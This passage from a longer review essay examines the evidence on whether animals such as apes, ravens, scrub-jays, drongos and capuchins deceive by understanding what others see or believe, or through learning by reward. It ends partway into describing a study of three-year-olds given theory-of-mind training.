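Heyes suggested that the apes might have been responding to colours and movements in the film rather than to a person with beliefs. Krupenye's team then replaced the people with moving shapes, and the apes no longer anticipated the outcome. This makes Heyes's explanation less likely, but the apes could still have used the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

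In 2019 Kano and his colleagues combined the film with the design of the goggles experiment. The man went behind a barrier while someone removed the object he was looking for. Beforehand, some apes had learned that they could see through such a barrier up close, and others had learned that they could not. Both kinds of barrier looked the same from a distance. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected the man to search in the wrong place. All the apes had watched the same film, so a rule about the man's visible behaviour cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that apes can anticipate how someone will act on a false belief.

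Evidence about where apes look does not show that they could act on what they expect, and similar tests with young children have proved hard to replicate. A 2017 experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues partly fills this gap. Apes that helped a person open a box responded differently depending on whether the person was right or wrong about where an object was. However, the apes may have distinguished only between someone who had seen the object move and someone who had not.

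The results for macaques are also mixed. Santos and her colleagues found that rhesus monkeys looked longer when a person who knew where an object was searched in the wrong place, which suggests surprise. When the person had a false belief, the monkeys seemed to have no expectation about where the person would search. In 2020 researchers in Japan reported that macaques looked toward the place where a mistaken person would search before the person got there, and that they stopped doing this when activity in part of their frontal cortex was suppressed.

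In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye returned to the question of whether apes recognize ignorance in others. They tested three male bonobos with a partner who would give them a treat if he could find it under one of three cups. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when he had not seen which cup it was under. The result is more surprising because the task was cooperative, though a bonobo could have learned to point whenever a screen had blocked the partner's view. The study shows that at least three apes adjusted what they communicated to what their partner had seen, which a deceiver would also need to do in order to mislead.

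### Taking a perspective and changing it

Most of these experiments test perspective taking and involve no deception. A subordinate that goes for food behind a barrier takes advantage of what the dominant cannot see, but does nothing to mislead the dominant. Hare and colleagues said it was unclear what a subordinate would do if allowed to move the barrier before the contest began.

The chimpanzees that chose a hidden route or an opaque tunnel came closer to deception, because they controlled what their competitor could see. But they kept him ignorant rather than giving him a false belief about where the food was. The apes in the false-belief tests had no one to deceive. Belle, Chloe and the chimpanzees studied by Woodruff and Premack are the best candidates for having planted a false belief, but their behaviour is the easiest to explain by learning from reward.

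*Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information (2017)* also studies misdirection, in a pair in which only the subordinate had seen where the food was. The researchers measured from moment to moment how the direction of her gaze and movement affected where the dominant searched, and found that she withheld information and misled him. Measuring the timing is an improvement on anecdote and shows how her behavior influenced the dominant, but it doesn't show whether she expected to change what he believed.

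An ape may be able to deceive another without expecting to change what it believes. Call discusses a young chimpanzee whose mother kept refusing to nurse him. He screamed and gestured as though an adolescent nearby had attacked him. He might have wanted his mother to believe he had been attacked. But he could also have worked out a plan from two things he already knew, that she comforts him when he screams near an adolescent and that he can nurse while she comforts him. Such a plan could be new and quite clever without taking her beliefs into account.

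A version of Menzel's experiment could distinguish these possibilities. The dominant chimpanzee would watch the experimenter hide the food on some days but not on others, and the subordinate would be able to see whether he was watching. Leading him the wrong way is worthwhile only if he does not already know where the food is. A subordinate who understood this should mislead him on days when he had not seen the food hidden, and run straight for it on days when he had. She should do this from the first trials and with a rival she had never misled before.

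## Ravens and jays protecting their food stores

Belle knew where the food was only because Menzel had shown her. Corvids, the family of birds that includes crows, ravens and jays, often know where food is because they hid it themselves. Most of them cache surplus food, meaning they hide it and come back for it later, and other corvids watch them and steal it.

According to Bugnyar's *Social cognition in ravens* (2013), dominant ravens at a large carcass keep the others off the exposed meat, fill their throat pouches and fly off to hide one load after another nearby. Some of the ravens that cannot get at the meat follow them. Captive ravens find another bird's cache mainly if they watched that bird make it, and smell is little or no help. Food is therefore fairly safe if no other bird saw where it went, but to hide it a raven has to land, dig and cover the spot, which shows any watcher where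 to look.

Ravens cache food far from other ravens or behind obstacles, and often stop and choose another site when a potential thief is near. Thieves usually wait until the cacher has left. Bugnyar describes a typical case in which a thief was flying towards a cache when a third raven appeared. The thief changed course and began digging about ten metres from the food. The newcomer drove it off, dug in the same spot, gave up and left. The thief then flew straight to the cache. In *Pilfering ravens, Corvus corax, adjust their behaviour to social context* (2006), Bugnyar and Heinrich prevented cachers from leaving and found that thieves first searched in the wrong places. Searching in the wrong places may be deception, but it could also be a displacement activity, like the grooming of Fossey's gorilla.

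Corvids matter to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis because they are only distantly related to primates. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no layered neocortex. If corvids and apes both deceive by taking account of what others see, they almost certainly evolved the ability separately, which makes corvids a more independent test of the hypothesis than another monkey species would be. Such deception in corvids would also mean that the neocortex is not essential for deception, even if its size predicts deception among primates. Corvids have large brains for their bodies. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, their brain-to-body ratio is the same as in chimpanzees, and researchers have often compared the two largest regions of the avian brain to the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

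### Jays that had been thieves

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported an experiment with 21 hand-raised California scrub-jays (often called western scrub-jays in the literature). A jay had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a sand-filled ice-cube tray, either in view of a jay in the next cage or with a towel blocking that jay's view. Three hours later it got its tray back, along with a new one, and could recover its worms in private and either eat them or hide them again (re-caching).

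The jays fell into three groups of seven, according to what they had done in an earlier experiment. One group had watched other jays cache and then stolen the food. Another had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, a jay hide it. The third had watched but never stolen. The researchers tested the first group twice, in California and again in Cambridge. The table gives the average proportion of recovered worms that the birds re-cached:

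| Earlier experience | Watched while caching | Cached in private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had watched and stolen (California) | 44% | 6% |
| Had watched and stolen (Cambridge) | 28% | 8% |
| Had stolen without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Had watched but never stolen | 10% | 6% |

The jays with experience of stealing re-cached much more after being watched, mostly in new places where the other jay would not know to look. The jays that had never stolen hardly re-cached at all.

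To test whether being watched had simply left the thieves restless for a few hours, the researchers had the birds that had both watched and stolen fill two trays in a row, one while another jay watched and one in private. The birds kept track of which tray the other jay had seen them use. When they later got both trays back together, they re-cached 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the private one.

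Nobody stole the jays' worms during the experiment, so they could not have learned to re-cache from losing food in it. The popular interpretation is that a jay that has stolen uses that experience to predict that other birds will steal too. But van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, point out that the thieves had also learned that a tray can move from one cage to another. Birds that had never stolen did not know this, and a jay in a neighbouring cage cannot normally reach the food. The comparison also depends on just seven birds that had never stolen, and the researchers tested each group separately instead of comparing the groups directly. The gap between 44% and 10% is large, but the experiment needs repeating with more birds.

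Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, then tested whether jays remember who had watched them. According to *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, one jay watched the cacher fill the first tray, and a different jay watched it fill the second. One of these watchers was then present when the cacher returned for its food. The cacher often moved the food that this watcher had seen it hide, sometimes back and forth several times, and left the other tray alone.

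Moving food around in front of a thief might confuse the thief about where the food ended up, which would make this closer to deception than re-caching in private. The cacher must have remembered which bird was associated with which tray, but it may have followed a rule such as "move food from the tray that this bird was near" without thinking about what either bird knew. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals* notes that the researchers did not think their result required a humanlike theory of mind.

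### A raven that led its rival away

Two ravens behaved much like Belle and Rock. In *Leading a conspecific away from food in ravens (Corvus corax)?*, Bugnyar and Kotrschal (2004) let four ravens search for food in clusters of boxes, only some of which contained any. A subordinate male found most of the food, and the dominant male began driving him off the boxes he had opened. As he lost more food, the subordinate began moving to empty clusters and opening boxes there. The dominant often followed, and the subordinate then hurried back to the food with a head start. Eventually the dominant learned not to follow and began looking for food himself.

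The subordinate did more than Chloe, the chimpanzee who turned aside when Pendesa ran at her, because he went on to open the empty boxes. But he developed the habit gradually, in response to losing food, and it worked whenever the dominant followed, so he could have learned it by reward (level 1). He might first have gone to the empty boxes just to get away from the dominant, and found the good boxes unguarded when he returned. The experiment involved only one pair of males, so it cannot show whether he intended to mislead his rival.

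### What a rival could see

Bugnyar's later experiments tested more directly whether ravens take into account what another bird can see. In one, a raven watched a person hide food in two places, with a different rival perched behind a curtain each time. In some trials the curtain was raised and the rival had a clear view. In others it was lowered, and the raven could see the rival through a window at perch height, but the rival could not see the food. The raven later had a chance to steal from both places, with a head start over one of the two rivals.

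If the curtain had been up, ravens went first to the food that that rival had seen. They showed no preference if the rival had been visible but unable to see the food, so they were not just remembering who had been present. Bugnyar accepts that they might have noticed small differences in how the rivals held their heads, since a bird that can see food may turn towards it. He thinks this unlikely because the same ravens had more than 100 trials in which to learn to use another's gaze to find hidden food, and failed.

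However, the rival was in view while the person hid the food, as the watcher had been in the scrub-jay experiments. A rule about where the rival was facing, of the kind Penn and Povinelli described, could therefore still explain the results. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) designed an experiment in which the ravens had no gaze to observe or remember.

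They used two rooms separated by a wooden wall. The wall had two windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a small peephole that the researchers could open or close. They tested the ravens in three stages:

1. With the peepholes closed, a raven cached food while another raven was in the next room. When the window covers were open, so that the other bird could see it, the raven finished its caches faster and returned less often to improve them than when the covers were closed. It could hear the other bird in both cases.
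2. Each raven learned to use a peephole. A person in the next room called it and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. When the raven looked through, the person hid the cheese, then opened the door and let the raven search for it. One of the ten ravens was afraid of the peepholes and took no further part.
3. The raven cached again with the window covers closed and one peephole open. The next room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played calls and wingbeats that the researchers had recorded from a raven in that room.

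The nine ravens finished their caches faster than when the covers and peepholes were all closed, and returned less often to improve them. They still went back to look at their caches, so they weren't just avoiding them. Avoiding touching the caches makes sense, because ravens readily notice which objects another raven touches.

The ravens could not have been responding to another raven's gaze, because there was no raven in the next room. They also could not have been remembering how other ravens behave at peepholes, because they had never seen another raven use one. They had only their own experience of looking through the hole and the sound of a raven on the other side. The experiment follows the same logic as the goggles test that Povinelli and Vonk proposed for chimpanzees. As with the apes that learned about the two barriers, the most natural explanation is that the ravens extended their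 own experience to another individual. This experiment is the best evidence for level 1.5 in corvids.

The experiment had no control with an open peephole and a silent room, so the open peephole may have changed the ravens' behaviour whether or not they heard anyone. Training had taught them that interesting things happen behind peepholes. Bugnyar and colleagues answer that the birds had never cached food beside an open peephole, which makes a learned habit unlikely but does not rule out distraction.

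The ravens' grasp of the other bird's view was also limited. Part of the caching room was out of sight from the open peephole, and a bird that worked out the lines of sight should have cached there. The ravens averaged 2.8 caches out of view and 1.8 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their review *Development of cognition in corvids*, Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) write that ravens appear to understand that others have their own "ideas, beliefs and desires". The peephole experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, since it tested only whether ravens take being seen into account.

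### Could stress explain re-caching?

Van der Vaart and colleagues tried to reproduce the scrub-jay results with a simulated bird that did not represent what other birds see or know. They gave it a memory based on models of human memory and made it cache more under stress. Its only learned social rule was to prefer caching far from other birds.

Being watched stresses the simulated bird, so it starts moving its worms around while it is still caching. It remembers every place it has used, including those it has since emptied. When it gets its tray back hours later, it searches many of the empty places, and each failure adds to its stress. It responds by re-caching the worms it does find. It therefore re-caches more after being watched, even though it no longer remembers that anyone watched it.

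The simulation matched the results of both parts of Emery and Clayton's experiment with experienced thieves. It also matched a later experiment in which scrub-jays re-cached more after a dominant bird watched them, and seemed to move food especially from the tray nearest the watcher. The match with dominance is not very impressive, because the researchers had programmed dominant watchers to be more stressful. The match with the near tray is more impressive. The simulated bird preferred to cache far from others, so it put fewer worms in that tray. Its later searches there failed more often, and these failures led it to re-cache more from that tray.

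A single mechanism thus explained several findings without a separate rule for each. But the researchers adjusted three settings to fit the real birds' behaviour, so a good match does not show that real jays work this way. They acknowledged this and listed predictions that others could test.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested whether failing to find food makes jays cache more. They removed all the peanuts that each of eight scrub-jays had hidden, about 14 on average, then gave each bird 40 more. The jays avoided the tray that had lost its peanuts, so they seemed to have noticed the theft, but they cached no more than when they searched a tray in which they had never hidden any.

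In their other experiment, each jay hid peanuts in the same tray twice, once while watched and once in private. The researchers had marked the peanuts to tell the two sets apart. The jays later re-cached more of the peanuts they had hidden while watched. This result is harder to explain with the simulation, because stress from searching a tray should make a jay move whatever lies nearby, whether or not it was watched when it hid each peanut.

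Stress may still play some part, since Thom and Clayton did not measure it directly and gave the jays new peanuts to cache instead of old ones to re-cache. They also did not record whether watched jays moved their food around during the first session, a step the rest of the simulation depends on. But the simulation cannot explain how jays remember which bird watched which tray. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing a particular watcher reminds the jay of the stress it felt when hiding that food. This is possible, but it makes the model less simple, and simplicity was part of its appeal.

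### Failures to replicate

Clayton's laboratory later failed to reproduce some of its own results. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, had given jays one tray behind a clear barrier and another behind an opaque one. The jays put a larger share of their food behind the opaque barrier when another jay was watching than when they were alone. A 2017 study, *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, had found that jays preferred to cache the food that a watching jay had just eaten its fill of and was therefore less likely to steal.

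In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the two findings. They expected jays to hide food out of view particularly when the watcher wanted that food. When this prediction failed, they tried to replicate each original result separately, also without success. In their closest repeat of the barrier experiment, the typical jay put 50% of its food behind the opaque barrier when watched and 44% when alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no significant effect in any of the five experiments, and in four of seven tests the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

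Each analysis included only seven to nine birds, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. They could also have missed a large one if the birds' behaviour had changed since the original studies about five years earlier. Many of the same jays had taken part in those studies and had kept finding their caches intact since then, so they may have learned that birds in the next compartment never stole. If so, a learned expectation of theft strongly influences whether jays protect their food. That fits learning by reward, but a jay that understood exactly what its neighbours could see would also have less reason to hide food from them if they never stole it.

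The original effects may also have been smaller than reported, or flukes. Small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect, which exaggerates the effects in the literature. No other laboratory kept Eurasian jays, so independent replication was not possible. Amodio and colleagues concluded that the effects were too unreliable to build further experiments on. They did not extend this conclusion to all corvids, and they noted that another result from the same jays has held up in repeated studies: males adjust which food they give their mates according to what the female has already eaten.

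The evidence for re-caching in scrub-jays is stronger. Emery and Clayton found it in two places with the same birds, and Thom and Clayton found it again with a different design, although Clayton worked on all of these studies. The raven experiments come from another group and use a different species, so problems with the jays would not affect them. But the peephole experiment tested only nine ravens, and a finding that important needs replication in a second laboratory.

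### Group life or caching?

Both explanations of corvid intelligence start from competition, because a bird needs to hide food only if others might steal it. But protecting a cache is a narrower problem than managing social life. The bird must remember where it hid food and which birds were watching, whereas the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis also involves rank, alliances and changing relationships.

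Clark's nutcrackers are less social than scrub-jays, yet they cache less when another bird is watching, which would be unexpected if group life were the main cause of cache protection. They also remember around 10,000 hiding places, according to Miller and colleagues, so caching can demand a lot of memory even in a species without a complex social life. Pinyon jays live in large flocks and routinely go on caching trips together. Neither species settles the question, but they suggest that the risk of theft affects how a corvid hides food more than the size of its group does.

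The case for social intelligence is stronger in ravens. Although breeding pairs defend territories on their own, Bugnyar (2023) argues in *Why are ravens smart?* that the years before breeding are socially demanding. His team has followed about 650 ravens at a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps, where many birds stay in non-breeding groups until they are five to eight years old. Birds come and go, yet the groups have a clear dominance hierarchy, and ravens remember former companions for years. They also intervene in one another's conflicts, sometimes using a dominant bird's fight as a chance to attack a bird that outranks them. This is much closer to what Humphrey and de Waal described in primates than anything in the caching experiments.

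Social life didn't necessarily come first. Ravens form these groups largely because they feed on carcasses, which are hard to find and often guarded, so Bugnyar regards social and foraging demands as intertwined. *Decision time modulates social foraging success in wild common ravens, Corvus corax*, a study of wild ravens stealing food from one another, also had results that fitted both the social and foraging explanations.

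Convergence with apes does not separate the social and ecological explanations of intelligence either, because apes and corvids both have long lives, varied diets, food that takes effort to find and companions they can gain from outwitting. Corvids therefore add only modest support for the hypothesis. They show that competition over food can favour attention to what rivals see, even in a brain quite unlike a primate's. But the demands of caching and theft explain the protective tactics better than group life in general does. Jackdaws, which are sociable corvids that hardly cache, would be a useful comparison. If they did as well as ravens in a version of the peephole test without hidden food, caching could not be the whole explanation.

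## False alarm calls and other deception learned by reward

Fork-tailed drongos, black birds of the African savannah, deceive other animals so often that researchers can count the deceptions in the wild, whereas the experiments on jays and ravens relied on small differences in how a few captive birds hid their food. Drongos follow animals that forage on the ground, such as meerkats (small mongooses) and pied babblers (sociable, ground-feeding birds), and catch insects that these animals disturb. When a drongo sees a hawk, it gives an alarm call and the other animals run for cover. It may also give an alarm call when there is no predator but a babbler has found a fat larva. If the babbler drops the larva and flees, the drongo eats it.

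Drongos' false alarm calls count as tactical deception only under Byrne and Whiten's later, looser definition, because the victims belong to other species and the false calls are not rare. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that drongos give about three false alarms for every true one.

### Drongos and their victims

Tom Flower followed 50 ringed drongos in the Kalahari Desert for 11 months. In *Fork-tailed drongos use deceptive mimicked alarm calls to steal food* (2011), he proposed that the birds imitate alarm calls to scare other species off their food. Stolen food made up about a quarter of their diet, according to National Geographic, and about half of the thefts involved a false alarm. When Flower played recordings to meerkats and babblers, they abandoned their food as readily for false alarms as for true ones, but not for other drongo calls. The victims were therefore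 reacting to a warning, not just to a noisy bird nearby.

Drongos can also take food by force. According to an account of this work from the University of Cape Town, they used false alarms mostly to get small items from larger species, which are harder to rob.

Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, extended the study to 64 drongos and recorded 688 attempted thefts in 847.5 hours, or about four every five hours. Stolen food made up 23% of what the drongos ate, by weight. Each drongo had 9 to 32 types of alarm call. Of the 51 types the researchers had recorded in false alarms, 45 were imitations of other species.

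To test what the imitations achieve, the researchers gave food to 20 babblers and played each of them four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart. One was a territorial call and the others were alarms: the drongo's own, an imitation of a starling's and an imitation of a babbler's. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm, and imitating a babbler worked no better than imitating a starling.

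In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms in succession. They responded more briefly to the third alarm when all three were the same, but their response did not decline when the third was different.

Wild drongos also varied their calls, changing them in about 74% of 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target. They were more likely to change the call after a failed attempt, and a new call was then more likely to succeed than the old one. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the drongos chose when to change, but the second playback experiment supports the idea that changing helps.

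### How reward alone could produce this

Flower told Live Science, in *Sly Birds Cleverly 'Cry Wolf' to Steal Food*, that drongos could manage all this with "a really simple rule of thumb", by keeping a call that works and changing one that doesn't. A standard learning rule leads to much the same behaviour:

new value = old value + rate × surprise

The value is what the animal expects to get from an act, and the surprise is what it gets minus what it expected. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the expectation.

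A hypothetical drongo has two alarm calls, its own (A) and an imitation of a starling's (B). A meal counts as 1, no meal as 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. At first the drongo expects no food from calling, so both calls have a value of 0. When it sees a real hawk, it gives call A. A babbler drops a larva, and the drongo eats it once the hawk has gone. The value of call A rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Another day, the same thing happens with call B. The drongo now expects food from both calls, so it may try one when there is no hawk.

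The babbler learns by the same rule. Its trust in a call is how strongly it expects a predator when it hears that call. Trust starts at 0.8 and the babbler's learning rate is 0.3, so after one false alarm its trust in that call falls to 0.8 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.56. Suppose the babbler flees if its trust is at least 0.3. Suppose also that the drongo always uses the call with the higher value, and starts with A because the two values are equal at first.

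| Attempt | Call | Value to the drongo beforehand | Babbler's trust beforehand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.80 | Babbler flees, drongo eats |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 0.56 | Babbler flees, drongo eats |
| 3 | A | 0.88 | 0.39 | Babbler flees, drongo eats |
| 4 | A | 0.94 | 0.27 | Babbler stays, drongo gets nothing |
| 5 | B | 0.50 | 0.80 | Babbler flees, drongo eats |

The failure on the fourth attempt halves the value of call A to 0.47, just below that of call B, so the drongo switches. The switch works because the babbler has learned to distrust only call A. This is deception at level 1, because the drongo has kept track only of its own meals, although an observer might think it had noticed the babbler's suspicion and set out to get round it.

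The babbler's trust in call A can also recover. It has dropped to 0.19 by the fifth attempt, but one call given for a real hawk would raise it to 0.43, enough to make the babbler flee again.

If drongos learn only from the food their calls win them, a victim's knowledge should affect their choice of call only by changing how much food they get. One could test this by letting a drongo watch another drongo use the starling call on a babbler until the babbler ignores it. If the watching drongo understood that the babbler no longer trusted the starling call, it should avoid that call from its first attempt. If it learned only from its own meals, it would start with whichever call had won it the most food. Avoiding the starling call would not prove mind-reading, though, because drongos may learn from one another's failures. Young drongos follow adults on their raids and start giving false alarms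 after seeing them do it.

The simple rule doesn't fit everything real drongos do. The comparison between new and repeated calls after a failure covered 60 attempts. If those were all the attempts that followed a failure, drongos must also have changed their call after more than half of their successes, which the drongo in the table never does. A real drongo may have learned that any call is less rewarding the second time. This is still learning by reward, but it requires the bird to remember which call it used last.

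It is also unclear how drongos come to match the call to the victim. Ten drongos that could imitate a particular victim's alarm used it more often against that species than against others. To learn this by reward, a drongo would need a separate value for each pairing of call and victim species, or 425 values for an average of 17 calls and 25 species to rob. Yet in the playbacks to babblers, matching brought no detectable extra reward. Perhaps drongos tend to repeat alarms they have heard recently, which near babblers would often be babbler alarms.

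### Capuchins at the feeding platform

Tufted capuchins, South American monkeys, use false alarms against members of their own group. Wheeler (2009, *Monkeys crying wolf?*) studied wild capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, where researchers put pieces of banana on platforms hung from trees. High-ranking monkeys can monopolise a platform, but low-ranking monkeys close to the food sometimes gave the "hiccup" call that normally warns of a predator on the ground. Listeners often ran higher into the trees while the caller moved in to feed.

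Discover's *Do tricky monkeys lie to their companions to snag more bananas* reports that alarms were about ten times as frequent as normal during these experiments, and that dominant monkeys fled from about 40% of the deceptive ones. The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead* reports that the monkeys called more when the bananas were on one or two platforms than on three or more, and that the total amount of food made no difference. This suggests that they were responding to competition, not just to the sight of bananas.

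But competition is also stressful, and monkeys' calls are closely tied to their emotions. A low-ranking monkey that cannot reach nearby food might hiccup because it is upset, and benefit by accident. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) tested this in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* by measuring stress hormones in droppings produced two to five hours after the monkeys visited the platforms. All 17 monkeys that gave false alarms did so more often at the platforms than elsewhere, and 15 called more when the food was concentrated on one or two platforms. If stress caused the calls, hormone levels should have followed the same pattern.

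Average hormone levels were only about half as high in periods with platforms as in periods without them, probably because natural food was scarce. Concentrating the food raised the levels, but if anything it raised them least in the monkeys that called most. The researchers also found no reliable difference in nine monkeys' levels between occasions when they had given a false alarm and occasions when they had not.

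These hormones are an imperfect measure of emotion, so Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017), in *Feeling anxious?*, counted how often monkeys scratched themselves, which they do more when anxious. The eight wild monkeys that gave false alarms scratched 0.45 times a minute at the platforms and 0.26 elsewhere. Monkeys that never gave false alarms also scratched more at the platforms, but the increase was smaller. Kean and colleagues concluded that a capuchin has to be anxious to give a false alarm but that anxiety alone does not explain which monkeys call. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain because it rests on a correlation. They acknowledge that a proper test would use drugs to raise or lower the monkeys' anxiety.

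Anxiety and reward could together produce false alarms. A low-ranking monkey near a platform gives a hiccup call because it is anxious, others flee, and it gets a piece of banana. It is then more likely to call the next time it is anxious. A dominant male already has the food, and a monkey at the edge of the group is too far away to reach it, so neither would be rewarded for calling, which matches the observed pattern of calls. Wheeler and colleagues also thought a learned association might be the most likely remaining explanation, but nobody has shown that capuchins can learn to give a predator alarm for food. Researchers have trained macaques to call for food, but with a call that macaques already associate with food.

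### Cuttlefish and cleaner fish

Deception that depends on the situation also occurs in animals very distant from primates. In 2012 Culum Brown and his colleagues reported that a courting male mourning cuttlefish sometimes displays his courtship pattern on the side of his body facing the female and a female's pattern on the side facing a rival. Males did this 39% of the time when there was exactly one rival and a receptive female, and never in other company. This is more flexible than a permanent disguise, but the males could have inherited a rule for when to use it. To find out, researchers would have to raise males that had never courted in front of a rival.

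Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus. Clients watch how a cleaner treats others and avoid one they have seen biting. Redouan Bshary reported in 2002 that the cleaners that cheated most were especially helpful to their smallest clients, and then tended to exploit another client. They may have been attracting larger fish to bite them. Learning by reward would be enough to explain this, since a cleaner that treats a small fish well in view of a large one soon has the large one within reach.

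### Did the mice intend to deceive?

d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, make a much stronger claim about wild black-striped mice near Warsaw. They put chocolate cream in wooden boxes measuring 35 by 40 centimetres, each with a single tube as its entrance and exit, and filmed the mice that came to eat. In 21 of 143 encounters, a mouse in the box moved to one side of the opening as another approached. In the clearest cases it kept still while the newcomer went past, then escaped through the tube behind the newcomer's back. The researchers consider this suggestive of "intentional tactical deception", by which they mean that the mouse acts in order to deceive and has some theory of mind.

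They reach this conclusion by ruling out instinct and learning. They argue that instinct would have sent the mouse to the far wall, away from the noise in the tube, and that evolution could not have prepared it for a plastic pipe. They reject learning because the first dodges came on day 7 of one study and day 10 of the other, before the cameras had recorded any fights in the boxes. They think the mice were combining past experience into a new solution.

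However, the absence of fights in the boxes reveals little about what the mice had learned elsewhere. The researchers did not mark them, so nobody knows any individual's history. Wild mice have presumably been chased many times, and may have learned to get out of the way, freeze, and run when the path is clear. d'Isa and colleagues consider learning in burrows unlikely because most burrows of these mice have several entrances and a mouse running through a plastic tube sounds different from one in a tunnel. These reasons make it unlikely that the mice had learned a fixed response to a particular sound, but they could still have learned a more general habit of avoiding other mice.

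In 12 of the 21 dodges, the mouse simply moved to the side of the opening. Sometimes it then interacted peacefully with the newcomer. Stepping aside is a sensible way to avoid a collision in a small box, and the researchers do not report how often mice stood beside the opening when no other mouse was coming.

The mice dodged in 36% of encounters with another species, mainly the larger, dominant yellow-necked mouse, but in only 11% of encounters with their own. This suggests they were avoiding dangerous opponents, much as the captive macaques kept their distance from the alpha male when mating.

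The better dodges look goal-directed, since the mouse waited for a good moment to leave. Calling them "intentional" is reasonable if it means only that the mouse was trying to get away. To show that it was trying to make the newcomer think the box was empty, researchers would have to vary what the newcomer could see. With a transparent tube, for example, the newcomer could see the hiding place before it came in. A mouse that understood this should stop hiding there, while one that had only learned to step aside would keep hiding there. d'Isa and colleagues themselves call intentional deception a hypothesis.

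### How false alarms lose their effect

Every false alarm makes the listener less likely to believe the next alarm. Over time, the listener's trust in a call settles near the proportion of calls that are true. If that proportion falls too low, the listener does better to ignore the call, which then stops working for deceptive and honest callers.

How rare real alarms must be before a babbler should ignore them depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose it loses one larva, worth 1 point, by fleeing, and 100 points by ignoring a real hawk. If one alarm in four is real, it loses an average of 25 points by ignoring an alarm and 1 by fleeing. It should keep fleeing unless fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The babbler in the table was much harder to fool, which kept the example short.

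This helps explain why so many known cases of frequent deception involve warnings of danger. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, describes male topi antelopes that snort as if they had seen a predator to stop receptive females from leaving. According to *Selective selfishness in alarm calling behaviour*, low-ranking great tits give false alarms to get at feeders. A baboon that stares at an empty horizon can repeat the trick less often if its companions can safely take a moment to check.

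Babblers have another reason to keep listening to drongos, which also warn them of real predators. These warnings let the babblers spend less time on the lookout and more time feeding. *Drongo sentinels* suggests that this may make up for some of the food they lose to theft.

Imitating other species also helps drongos deceive. According to National Geographic, babblers largely ignore false versions of the drongo's own alarm but still flee when it imitates a starling's. Starlings may give mostly honest alarms, and each of these would restore some of the trust babblers lose in the call when drongos fake it.

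Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that capuchins often ignore alarm calls when they are competing for food at feeding platforms. False calls sound the same as real ones, so the listeners are probably responding to the situation. They may have learned that alarms near a platform are unreliable, or they may just be reluctant to leave the food.

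Listeners can better protect themselves from false alarms by keeping track of who is calling. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, studied Siberian jays, which live in small territorial groups. Neighbours sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at food. In playback experiments, breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after warnings from a former group member than after warnings from a neighbour or a stranger.

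This kind of trust seriously hinders deception among animals that know each other and meet repeatedly, because a deceiver cannot escape its reputation by changing the signal. If the babbler in the example had judged the drongo instead of the call, the drongo would have stolen three meals, and then neither call would have worked until it had given a real warning.

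## Young children who begin to lie

A drongo may not need a theory of mind to deceive, but having one might still make an individual more likely to deceive. Animal experiments can hardly test this. Apes may anticipate how someone with a false belief will act, but nobody knows how to teach this ability to an ape that lacks it and then see whether the ape deceives more. Most children fail false-belief tests until they are four or five, but some can be taught to understand false beliefs earlier. Researchers can therefore teach a randomly chosen group of three-year-olds and compare how often the taught and untaught children deceive.

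### The training trial

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) had children in China play a hiding game. Each child picked a favourite sticker, which they could keep only by winning ten candies. The child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and always looked under the cup the child pointed to. She kept the candy if she found it, and otherwise the child kept it, so children could win a round only by lying.

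According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds. They randomly assigned each child to one of two kinds of training, given in six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about minds. For example, an adult showed the child a pencil box, asked what was inside, and opened it to reveal something else. The child then had to work out what another person would think was in the box. The control group learned about quantities and other physical concepts.

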